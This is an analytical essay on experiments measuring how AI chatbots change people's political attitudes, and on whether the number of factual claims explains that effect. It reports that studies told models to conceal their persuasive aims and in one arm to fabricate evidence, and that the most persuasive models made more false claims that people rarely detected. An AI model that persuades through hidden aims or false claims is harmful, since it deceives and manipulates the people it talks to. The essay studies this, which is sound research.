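The last few ratios are unstable because their denominators are small, but chance can't explain the whole pattern. At 0.30 pp per claim, the norms prompt should have been 2.3 pp more persuasive than the basic prompt. Instead it was 0.91 pp less persuasive (95% CI −1.82 to 0.00).

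The norms prompt produced about 12 claims per conversation, nearly as many as the mega and debate prompts, but people who got the mega prompt ended up 2.8 pp more favourable than those who got the norms prompt. The kind of claim may explain the difference. The norms prompt calls for figures on how many people support a policy, while the mega prompt also allows evidence about what the policy would do. Many of the norms claims are what Coppock calls group cues.

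The average slope could still be about right if the prompts' other effects were unrelated to how many claims they add, since some would push the slope up and others down. With only eight prompts, though, these effects may not cancel out. They may also be related to the number of claims, because the prompt that added the most claims also asked for new information, expert opinions and an authoritative presentation. The 0.30 pp is best understood as the gain that tended to accompany an extra claim, including the effects of anything else that came with it.

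### What "explains 44%" means

For the second part of the analysis, the researchers looked beyond the prompts to every condition they had randomized. They describe this as a supplementary analysis and do not mark it as preregistered. It works like this:

1. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts the number of claims in each condition from the study, model, training method, prompt and personalization.
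2. A linear regression uses that prediction, along with people's earlier attitudes and the study they were in, to predict their attitudes afterwards.
3. The researchers compare how well this regression fits with how well two others do. The baseline leaves out the predicted number of claims. The upper bound adds the predictions of another random forest, trained directly on the attitude change in each condition.

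In the first step, the predictions for each conversation come from a forest trained without that conversation. Otherwise, the forest could seem to predict well just because it had memorized chance differences.

The share explained is then

(fit with predicted claims − baseline fit) / (upper-bound fit − baseline fit)

Suppose the baseline explains 60% of the variation in final attitudes and the upper bound explains 60.5%. If adding the predicted number of claims to the baseline raises its figure to 60.22%, that is 0.22 of a possible 0.5 points, or 44%. The gap between the baseline and the upper bound would be small in any real study of this kind, because people's attitudes differ far more than the effects of different chatbots do.

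Using this method, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that information density explains 44% of the variability in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among models that commercial developers had trained for conversation. They give no interval for either percentage. If the second forest missed some real differences between conditions, the upper bound would be too low and both percentages too high.

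The 44% is the share of the differences between conditions that information density explains, not the share of persuasion that came from facts, so it depends on which conditions the researchers included. Adding a chatbot that insulted people would have lowered the percentage, even if facts had remained just as persuasive.

This may also help explain why the percentage is higher for commercial models. The full set of conditions includes some very weak models. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, shifted attitudes by only 1.2 pp in Study 1, compared with 8.7 pp for the largest Llama model. Much of that gap may come from whether the model can hold a sensible conversation, which a count of its claims would measure poorly.

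The slope gives a rough idea of how different the share of persuasion could be. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims and had an effect of 9.4 pp. At 0.30 pp each, the claims would account for 1.7 pp, or 18% of the effect. This calculation assumes that the slope is causal and that the tenth claim adds as much as the first. Either assumption could be wrong.

The results for prompts that produced few claims also suggest that checkable facts account for less than half of the average effect. Deep canvassing averaged between 0.9 and 2.5 claims per conversation, depending on the study, and still moved people by about 7 percentage points. Reasons that can't be fact-checked may explain part of that effect, but the facts that GPT-4o counted can't explain most of it.

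### Checking the slope against other results

If each claim really adds 0.30 pp, we should be able to predict the effect of any change to the chatbot from the number of claims the change adds. The predictions below use 0.30 pp per claim.

| Change | Extra claims | Predicted gain (pp) | Observed gain (pp, 95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information prompt, Study 1, first conversation | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.41 (0.47 to 2.36) |
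| Information prompt, Study 1, second conversation | 6.4 | 1.9 | 2.65 (1.87 to 3.43) |
| Information prompt, Study 2 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 2.05 (1.02 to 3.09) |
| Information prompt, Study 3 | 17.5 | 5.2 | 2.81 (1.89 to 3.74) |
| Reward model, Llama models, Study 2 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) |
| Fine-tuning, Llama models, Study 2 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) |
| Reward model, commercial models, Study 2 | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.08 (−1.05 to 0.88) |
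| Reward model, commercial models, Study 3 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.80 (0.33 to 1.26) |
| Most persuasive conditions compared with the average | 16.9 | 5.1 | 6.5 |

On average, the information prompt looks consistent with the slope. Its overall advantage of 2.29 pp corresponds to about 7.6 extra claims on that slope, and it added about 9 when we average the studies with the weights used for its effect on attitudes. But the slope fits Study 3 poorly, because the prompt added nearly three times as many claims there as in the other studies, while its persuasive advantage was barely larger. The first four rows also aren't an independent test, because the researchers estimated the slope from the same averages.

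The reward model is a better test, and the slope explains little of its effect. With the Llama models, the extra claims account for only 0.35 of the 2.32 pp gain in persuasion, or about 15%. Even at Study 2's slope of 0.38, they would account for less than a fifth. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the reward model increased both claims and persuasion, and both increases were smaller with commercial models, but the increase in claims is far too small to explain the increase in persuasion.

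This is less surprising given how the reward model chose between candidate replies. The researchers had trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far the person's attitude would shift, as well as other things, including the person's next reply and ratings of enjoyment, learning, argument strength and feeling understood. It could therefore choose a reply that answered the person's objection well over one that listed more facts.

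Some of the missing gain may come from information that the count leaves out. The reward model raised agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot" by 3.28 points on a 100-point scale. In an exploratory analysis across prompts, each extra point on that scale corresponded to 0.40 pp more persuasion. At that rate, the increase in perceived learning would account for 1.3 pp, more than half of the reward model's gain. However, people may rate their learning higher because they changed their minds, so this calculation could overstate the role of information.

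The slope fits the most persuasive conditions much better. Another random forest used the model, prompt and other randomized features to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive. Their effect averaged 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp overall, and they contained an average of 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6 overall. At 0.30 pp per claim, the difference in claims would account for 5.1 of the extra 6.5 pp. But conditions with strong models and the information prompt probably dominate this group, so the 5.1 pp probably also includes the effects of other things those models do well.

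A later study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared AI and human persuaders, offers another, weak check on the slope. It let 43 elite debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards, the debaters made 54% more claims, or about 1.6 extra per conversation, and their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 pp, which was not statistically significant (95% CI −0.5 to 2.5). The slope would predict a gain of roughly 0.5 pp from that many extra claims, so the result is compatible with both the prediction and no effect.

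### Differences between models

The value of a claim also seems to depend on which model makes it. For each model in Study 3, we can compare the information prompt with the other seven prompts combined.

| Model | Extra claims with the information prompt | Effect with other prompts (pp) | Effect with the information prompt (pp) | Gain per extra claim (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 14.0 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 0.36 |
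| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 10.4 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 18.4 | 11.8 | 15.4 | 0.19 |
| Grok-3 | 22.2 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 0.13 |

Grok-3 made the most claims but had the smallest persuasive gain per claim. With the information prompt, it made 13 more claims per conversation than GPT-4.5 and was 3.7 pp less persuasive. The gains per claim are imprecise, particularly for Grok-3, which had fewer participants, but the gap between Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 is probably too large to be due to chance.

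The researchers preregistered tests of whether the information prompt increases claims and persuasion more for some models than for others. The prompt added more claims for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and for GPT-4.5 than for the older GPT-4o. Each claim may have added less persuasion for Grok-3 partly because its claims were less believable. Under the information prompt, the fact-checking model rated 45% of Grok-3's claims as accurate, compared with 72% of GPT-4.5's.

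### Length, argument quality and apparent expertise

Longer conversations can't explain the information prompt's advantage, although a chatbot may make more claims simply because it says more. In Study 3, the three OpenAI models sent an average of 6.5 messages per conversation under the information prompt, 6.9 under the basic prompt and 7.7 under deep canvassing, which persuaded people least. The reward model also made the Llama models more persuasive while slightly shortening their conversations.

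The messages themselves may still have been longer. The published conversation statistics count messages, not words, so they can't rule this out. The later comparison of AI and human persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues makes length alone an unlikely explanation, because the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. But longer messages usually contain more claims, so statistical adjustment can't fully separate their effects. The experiment that capped the AI's output can't separate them either, because the cap reduced both.

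Argument quality is a more serious alternative explanation. A model that knows more can offer more facts, but it can also choose better facts and explain them more clearly. An analysis of inaccurate claims shows how much the number of claims can reflect the quality of the model. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted the average attitude change in each condition from its total number of claims and its number of inaccurate claims. In Study 3, each accurate claim was associated with 0.31 percentage points more attitude change, and each inaccurate claim with only 0.01 points more (0.31 − 0.30).

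In the first set of conversations in Study 1, the same calculation gives about −2.2 pp for each inaccurate claim. A single false statement is unlikely to do that much damage, especially when few people would notice it. The estimate is better explained by the weakest models making more errors and also arguing badly than by people telling true claims from false ones. A high number of inaccurate claims would then be a sign of a poor model, and a high number of accurate ones may partly be a sign of a good one.

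The reward model's choices allow a more direct test of quality. At every turn, it rejected at least 11 replies that the same model had written for the same person under the same prompt. Raters could judge how relevant, clear and well supported the chosen and rejected replies were, without knowing which were which. If the chosen replies made about as many claims as the rejected ones but answered objections better, quality would explain much of the gap that the number of claims doesn't explain.

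Apparent expertise could also account for part of the slope. A chatbot that cites research and uses precise figures may seem knowledgeable, and people may accept its conclusion without considering the figures. If sounding informed were enough, invented evidence should persuade as well as real evidence. In Study 2, the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. This had no significant effect on persuasion compared with the ordinary information prompt (−0.73 pp, 95% CI −1.74 to 0.28). But the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so participants saw nearly the same mixture of true and false claims under both prompts, which makes this a weak test of whether invented evidence persuades as well as real evidence.

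What people believe about the speaker clearly affects how much they are persuaded. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 UK adults talked with the same chatbot, which always had the information prompt. One group saw a card saying that the chatbot was an AI. Another group's card also revealed the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and its instruction to hide its goal. Attitudes shifted by 13.1 points in the first group but only 6.3 in the second. Both groups probably heard about the same number of claims, because the chatbot's server had no data on which card a person had seen, and people who saw the fuller card didn't leave the conversation sooner.

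An estimate such as 0.30 percentage points per claim therefore applies to a particular kind of speaker and audience. In the 707-issue study, researchers prompted the models to conceal that they were trying to persuade. Each claim might persuade less in a campaign that had to disclose its aims. If so, researchers could test whether people discount the facts or resist everything else the chatbot does by varying the number of claims and the disclosure independently in one experiment.

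## Limiting how much the AI can say

If the amount of information drives persuasion, an AI that can say less should persuade people less. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders by making some of the AI's messages as short and slow as a person's. The AI's lead over the best human group disappeared. This is probably the closest researchers have come to controlling the volume of information in a live conversation, but the limit changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims.

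### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The study ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations. Three of its four experiments measured attitudes, and the fourth measured donations to charity. In the attitude experiments, participants rated one of ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the policy again. The typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

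The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all had the information prompt. Their human opponents had strong incentives. In most groups, the four best persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000, and some groups also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they compared with the AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
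|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople from Prolific | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Knew the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, working with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

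The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 Prolific workers who had competed over three weeks. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the policy positions that everyone argued for. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments clearly matched the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of them, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 percentage points, which was 4.0 points below the AI's average.

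The AI's lead was larger among participants who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 pp, compared with 5.4 pp among those who knew more), which fits the idea that the AI won by informing people. But people who know little about an issue may also hold their views less firmly, which would make them easier to persuade by any method.

### Shorter and slower messages

In the first experiment, elite debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The second experiment therefore added a constrained AI, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message. Software delayed each reply by a random time around the 92-second target.

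To keep the average length on target, the researchers reset each model's word limit every day, using the formula

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. The result, ℓ, is the number of words to request that day. Suppose E is 51 and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample. Then

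ℓ = (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45

If the model averages 45 words for the remaining 60%, its overall average will be 51. This matches the average message length but not the length of each message. Late corrections can also be large. A model that has averaged 55 words after 90% of the sample would have to average 15 words for the rest to reach 51. Some participants may therefore have talked with a much terser AI than others did.

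The limit removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters, which was 4.1 pp (95% CI 2.5 to 5.7) without the limit and 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6) with it. In a direct comparison between the two versions of the AI, the limit reduced persuasion by 4.2 pp (2.8 to 5.5). Participants didn't leave the limited AI sooner, so shorter conversations can't explain the reduction.

The constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, but kept roughly 70% of the unconstrained AI's persuasive effect. If the claims produce the effect, the first dozen account for much more of it than the next 25.

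Participants also rated their conversation partner. The limit lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the limit mainly affected information, not warmth or rapport. The two ratings related to information did fall the most, but the other two fell by more than half as much.

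### Do claims account for the AI's lead?

Across 13 conditions in the first two experiments, the average number of claims closely tracked persuasion. The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 to 6 counts as much as going from 15 to 30. A straight line on that scale accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as good among the human groups alone (0.89) and the AI conditions alone (0.90).

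The figure for humans rests on only four groups: laypeople, tournament winners, and debaters before and after coaching. With four points, two unrelated quantities will produce an R² of at least 0.89 about 6% of the time. These groups also differ in general skill. Debaters use more facts than laypeople, but they are probably also better at finding the weak point in an objection.

The researchers then tested whether the number of claims could explain the AI's lead. They predicted people's final attitudes from the logarithm of the number of claims and from whether the persuader was human. When they excluded the constrained AI, human persuaders were 0.9 pp less persuasive than an AI that made the same number of claims (95% CI −3.0 to 1.1). When they included it, humans were 1.4 pp more persuasive (−0.1 to 3.0). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the AI's lead essentially disappeared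 after adjusting for the number of claims.

The unconstrained AI averaged about 37 claims, and the debaters averaged only a few. The first estimate of how they compare at the same number of claims therefore depends heavily on the assumption that persuasion follows a logarithmic curve across that gap. The second estimate is more informative because the constrained AI made about 12 claims, which is closer to the human range. It suggests that people may be slightly more persuasive than AI with the same number of claims.

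### A tie that the claims don't predict

Coaching raised the debaters' average by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3.0 to 4.6. The constrained AI made about 12. If the number of claims determined persuasion, the AI should have been more persuasive than the coached debaters.

The two versions of the AI show how large that lead should have been. Cutting claims from 37 to 12 cost 4.2 pp, so a logarithmic curve through those two points has a slope of

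4.2 / ln(37/12) = 3.7

This is equivalent to 2.6 pp for each doubling of claims. The predicted lead of the constrained AI over the coached debaters is then

3.7 × ln(12/4.6) = 3.6 pp

The observed difference was zero, and the upper end of its confidence interval was 1.6 pp. Even if the limit reduced the AI's effect by only 2.8 pp, the lower end of the confidence interval for that reduction, the curve would predict a lead of 2.4 pp.

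The debaters may have made up for making fewer claims by choosing better facts, giving reasons that can't be fact-checked, or responding more skilfully to what the person said. Or the automated count may have missed claims in the debaters' looser writing, though it would have had to miss about 60% of them to explain the whole discrepancy.

Total length predicts the tie better. Multiplying the average words per message by the average number of turns gives rough totals for each group.

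| Persuader | Words per message | Turns | Words per conversation | Claims | Words per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 37 | 52 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 6.4 | 350 | 12 | 29 |
| Coached debaters | 61 | 4.7 | 290 | 4.6 | 62 |

The same calculation with words instead of claims predicts that the constrained AI would lead the coached debaters by 0.5 pp, which is well within the confidence interval. Based on these three averages alone, the amount of text explains the results better than the number of facts.

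Three averages are too few to settle the question, and the researchers' own model suggests the opposite, because persuasion was more strongly associated with the number of claims than with the number of words. Neither analysis shows what would happen if an AI made more claims in the same number of words.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI had an advantage over human persuaders who relied on stories or listening, so it didn't win only because its opponents tried to compete with it on facts. But persuaders chose their own approach, and those who told stories may have done so because they knew less about the policy. Randomly assigning approaches to equally skilled people would better test how persuasive stories and listening are.

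### What coaching tested

Coaching addressed the same question by helping people say more, rather than making the AI say less. The debaters practised against the AI in two four-hour sessions. They could also see its prompt and read their own earlier conversations, each marked with how much it had shifted the other person's attitude.

Afterwards they wrote about 19% more words per message and made more claims, but their 1.0 pp gain in persuasion was not statistically significant.

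This result is too imprecise to be evidence against the importance of claims. The logarithmic curve predicts a gain of about 1.6 pp from the extra claims, and the confidence interval extends to 2.5 pp. If the true gain were 1.6 pp, the comparison would have had only about a 55% chance of detecting it. A significant gain would not have isolated the effect of claims either, because the debaters had also practised more, written longer messages and learned which of their earlier arguments had worked.

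### What else the limit changed

The AI was limited in both the length and speed of its replies, so the 4.2 pp loss could come from either restriction. At 92 seconds per reply and 6.4 turns, a typical participant spent almost ten minutes waiting. Some may have lost interest or started doing something else. Others may have used the time to think of counterarguments. The debaters were slow too, so delay is unlikely to explain why they tied with the constrained AI, but it could explain part of the gap between the constrained and unconstrained AI.

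Short messages also leave less room for explanation, and the constrained AI used fewer words per claim. A reader who learns that a bus trial cost £400,000 needs some comparison to judge whether that is a lot. An AI that has to be brief may keep the figure and drop the comparison. It would then be less persuasive partly because its claims were harder to understand.

The AI's choice of facts could instead lead the experiment to understate the value of an average claim. An AI with room for 12 claims will probably try to keep its strongest 12, and removing 25 weak claims should reduce persuasion less than removing 25 at random.

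The limit also made the AI seem more human, raising ratings on that item by 7.5 points. This could matter if people respond differently to arguments they think come from a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking with another person. Those who believed they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought of an AI's position as fixed, so they had little reason to try to change it.

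If the same thing happened with the UK policies, the constrained AI was less persuasive partly because people thought it was human and argued back. But Ballot and colleagues found the opposite with COVID-19 conspiracy theories, so the direction of any bias is uncertain.

Most of these possibilities would be easy to test. A factorial version of the experiment would assign length and delay separately, producing four AIs: long and fast, long and slow, short and fast, and short and slow. If the short, fast AI lost as much persuasiveness as the short, slow one, delay would not be the reason for the loss.

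### Shorter messages that still worked

Length has not always mattered. In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, one arm told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. These are the word and claim counts for the arms that changed the AI's messages most:

| Arm | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
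| Full chatbot | 1,226 | 26.5 | 10.9 |
| Concise | 588 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Facts only | 1,340 | 33.4 | 11.6 |
| No facts | 829 | 7.2 | 3.8 |

Halving the length did not noticeably weaken the chatbot's effect. The concise version also wrote 29% fewer words than the no-facts version yet reduced belief more than three times as much, so the amount of text alone can't explain the difference.

The number of claims may not explain the difference between the two arms, because the no-facts prompt also prohibited reasoning. Among the three arms that could use facts, more claims did not bring a larger fall in belief, but the experiment could have missed a modest relationship. On the UK curve, going from 17.7 to 33.4 claims would add about 2.4 points, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

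In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues cut the conversation to a single message from the AI, tailored to the person's theory. Belief in the theory fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full dialogue. Measured against the control group, the single message had an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect (95% credible interval 58% to 101%). The constrained AI in the UK also kept most of its persuasive effect.

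The concise AI may have lost less than the constrained one because its limit was less strict. It wrote almost 200 words in its first message, about four times the target in the UK study, and kept two thirds of its claims. It also replied without an artificial delay. And because participants had just explained their reasons for believing a particular theory, a few well-chosen facts could address those reasons directly. Someone's opinion of the pension age may depend on many considerations, which would take longer to address.

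Researchers have also limited length in experiments where language models try to persuade one another. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports that raising the maximum message length made messages more persuasive, particularly on questions with objective answers, but warns that excessive length can dilute a message. This dilution might begin at shorter lengths for people, who, unlike models, can get bored or skim.

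### Setting the number of claims directly

No published experiment on AI persuasion appears to have varied the number of claims while keeping message length the same. Psychologists have set the number of claims in simpler situations. In one experiment in *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide*, 198 Norwegian business students imagined applying for a job at an ocean-farming company and hearing claims about its environmental record from a friend who worked there. Software randomly assigned each student to see positive or negative claims, and those who saw positive ones read two, three or four.

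A list of four claims is also longer than a list of two, so this design doesn't separate facts from length. An experiment on AI would need pairs of replies more like these, each of which has 32 words:

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| One statistic, explained | Last winter's trial carried 1,100 passengers a night. That matters because people who work late have few other ways home, and a service they can count on lets them take those shifts. |
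| Four statistics | Last winter's trial carried 1,100 passengers a night. A third of them were hospital or warehouse staff. It cost £400,000, and drink-driving arrests fell by 12 percent while the buses were running. |

The pair also shows a limit of the design. When a fact is removed, something else has to fill the space, and here it is an explanation. Comparing the two replies therefore measures the effect of replacing explanation with facts, not of adding facts. To measure both effects, researchers would also have to vary length, for example by testing replies with two and four claims at both 60 and 120 words.

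| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 60 words and 2 claims, against 120 words and 2 claims | Explaining the same facts more fully |
| 120 words and 2 claims, against 120 words and 4 claims | Replacing explanation with more facts |
| 60 words and 2 claims, against 120 words and 4 claims | Saying twice as much |

If doubling both words and claims made the AI more persuasive, but the two kinds of 120-word reply were equally persuasive, then the apparent effect of information density would be due to the length of the replies, not the number of separate claims in them.

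The extra facts should also be as strong as the first ones. *The paradox of argument strength* reports that weak arguments can undermine a strong one. Before the experiment, 30 students rated 16 arguments for renovating a public swimming pool on a five-point scale. Lower energy consumption averaged 4.43 and removing scratches from the tiles averaged 2.23. Adding two weak claims to an AI's two strong ones might make it less persuasive, even if adding another strong claim would have helped.

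Researchers could avoid this by collecting facts about each policy in advance and having a separate group rate them. For each reply, the AI would draw the required number from facts with similar ratings. A second model would check the reply's length and number of claims before the participant saw it, and send it back for rewriting if either was wrong. Every conversation would have the same number of turns and the same delay, so curious participants couldn't hear more claims than others.

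If the AI draws facts at random, many will not address what the person has just said. If it always picks the most relevant ones, the two-claim version will contain better facts on average than the four-claim version. Researchers could test both ways of choosing facts to see how much the choice matters.

An experiment like this would not have to be very large. Assuming a residual standard deviation of 20 points and 80% power, comparing two claims with four would take about 930 people per arm if the claims account for the entire slope of 2.6 pp per doubling, and about 3,700 if they account for half of it. Comparing two claims with eight would reduce the 3,700 to about 930, but eight claims leave little room for explanation in a 120-word reply.

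## Whether many claims persuade as evidence or as a sign of strength

An experiment that varied the number of claims and kept the length constant would show whether extra claims persuade people, but not why. People might weigh each fact and find the case stronger, or they might notice only that the chatbot has figures for everything and conclude that it must be right. If the second response is common, piling up claims is itself a persuasive technique, and the finding that information drives AI persuasion is weaker evidence that the facts themselves persuade people.

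### Three explanations

In their 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues list three ways that making more claims could persuade people, and say that their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add some evidence. More claims may make it more likely that the listener hears the one that matters most to them. Or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without examining the claims themselves.

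The idea that one claim has to match the listener's concern is easy to put into numbers. Suppose each fact about night buses has a 10% chance of addressing what a particular person cares about, and one such fact is enough to change their mind. The chance that at least one of n facts will do so is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is 41% for 5 facts, 65% for 10, 88% for 20 and 99% for 40. The first few facts add the most, which fits the diminishing returns in the comparison of AI and human persuaders. But the same kind of curve would appear if a chatbot gave its best evidence first, or if 40 claims looked hardly more impressive than 20, so the curve's shape can't show which explanation is right.

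A better test is to add claims that a careful listener would discount. The explanations make different predictions about them.

| Added claim | If each claim adds evidence | If one claim has to match a concern | If number signals strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| False but believable: drink-driving arrests fell by 40 percent (the real figure is 12) | Persuades more than the true figure | Persuades people who care about drink-driving | Persuades as much as any other claim |
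| Weak: a councillor's cousin likes the buses | Adds little | Adds little | Persuades as much as any other claim |
| Irrelevant: the bus depot opened in 1987 | Adds nothing | Adds nothing | Persuades as much as any other claim, unless people notice the padding |

All three explanations predict that a false claim will persuade someone who believes it, so showing that false claims persuade people doesn't help to choose between them. Testing weak and irrelevant claims is more useful, because these should persuade only if people respond to the number of claims. Telling accumulating evidence apart from matching requires a different test. Researchers could first ask people what worries them about a policy, then give some of them one good fact about that worry and others the same fact plus nineteen more. If matching explains the persuasion, the extra nineteen should add almost nothing.

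### Nine arguments or three

Psychologists have studied this problem with written messages for decades. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo had students read either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for making undergraduates pass a comprehensive exam before they graduate. The researchers led some students to think the exam might affect them and others to think it wouldn't.

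Students with nothing at stake agreed more after reading nine arguments than after three, even if the arguments were weak. Students who might have to take the exam agreed more after nine than after three only if the arguments were strong. The number of arguments can therefore work as a cue for people who aren't thinking hard and as evidence for people who are.

In this research, a message is "strong" if people who think about it have mostly favourable thoughts, a definition that *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) attributes to Petty and Cacioppo. A strong argument doesn't have to be true or logically sound, and an invented statistic could easily qualify. The definition also makes the theory hard to refute, an objection the paper takes from Daniel O'Keefe. If supposedly strong arguments failed to persuade careful readers, defenders of the theory could say that the arguments hadn't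 been strong after all.

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, found a similar division between people who knew a lot about an issue and people who knew little. They asked 120 students to list facts about protecting the environment and times they had acted on the issue. One to two weeks later, each student read an interview with someone who gave three reasons for not strongly favouring protection. The strong reasons came with evidence from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. One source for the weak reasons was a friend's father on the board of a car company. The long versions used about twice as many words as the short ones to say essentially the same thing.

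Among students who had listed the least, the long versions shifted opinions by about 1.5 points more than the short ones on a 15-point scale. Length had no detectable effect on the others. Students who had listed the most were more persuaded by strong reasons than by weak ones. This suggests that people who can't judge an argument may use its length as a guide. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because each version had only 8 to 14 readers at each level of knowledge, and the overall test of whether the effect of length depended on knowledge was not significant. On average, readers rated the speaker as slightly more expert when the message was long. But those who had listed the least gave nearly the same ratings either way, so apparent expertise doesn't seem to explain why length swayed them.

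An earlier experiment, reported in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), fits less neatly. It gave people either two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable communicator. People who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments, and the communicator's likability made no difference. People who expected to discuss something else responded to likability, but the number of arguments had no significant effect. Perhaps they didn't use the number as a shortcut because likability was an easier one. If so, whether the number of arguments works as a cue depends on what other cues are available, and a chatbot with no face, party or reputation offers few.

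It isn't clear which of these readers the participants in AI experiments resemble. Survey workers assigned a random policy may have little at stake, but many stayed for seven turns when two would have earned the same pay. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue. Wood and colleagues' result would lead us to expect this if the volume of claims impressed those people, but the difference was only 1.6 percentage points.

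Some results from AI experiments count against the idea that the number of claims alone is enough to persuade. In the 707-issue study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the norms prompt and Grok-3 both produced many claims but persuaded people less than the number of claims would predict. The Grok-3 result is weaker evidence, because someone impressed by 22 claims may not be more impressed by 35.

### More persuasive and less accurate

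In the 707-issue study, 81% of claims were rated accurate overall, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This seems surprising if claims persuade by adding evidence, because one would expect true claims to work better than false ones.

| Change | Persuasive effect (pp) | Claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of the others, GPT-4o (March 2025) | +3.5 | −16 |
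| Information prompt instead of the others, GPT-4.5 (Study 3) | +5.0 | −10 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to fabricate, largest Llama model | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

In the most persuasive conditions in the whole study, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

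These figures could mean that falsehoods persuade people especially well, since a model that invents evidence can always make it impressive. Or the falsehoods could be a by-product of the information prompt. To follow it, a model has to give strong evidence that the person probably hasn't seen, which means going beyond the best-known facts, where it may make more mistakes.

Instructing the largest Llama model to fabricate did not make it significantly more persuasive (p = .157), which Hackenburg and colleagues see as some support for the by-product explanation. But the instruction barely changed how many of the model's claims were false.

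Inaccurate claims also had no significant positive effect in any of the studies once the total number of claims was held constant. If the total stays the same, an extra false claim has to replace a true one. The analysis therefore suggests that replacing true claims with false ones didn't make a condition more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the false claims had no effect.

The information prompt produced many false claims, even though they were a by-product. With that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation and was 62% accurate, so roughly 17 claims were true and 11 false. With the other prompts, it made about 9 claims and was 78% accurate, so roughly 7 were true and 2 false. People therefore heard more than twice as many true claims with the information prompt, and about five times as many false ones.

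### Whether people notice falsehoods

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues offers more direct evidence on whether listeners can tell true claims from false ones. They asked participants whether their conversation partner had "lied or made things up" and compared the answers with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, so the share of inaccurate claims accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in people's suspicions. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely related to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

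The question about lying may understate what people noticed, because a person could doubt a figure but assume that their partner had made an honest mistake. But the persuasion results also suggest that people did not ignore the false claims. Across conditions, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.75), less than the 89% for all claims. If people had ignored the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the total did.

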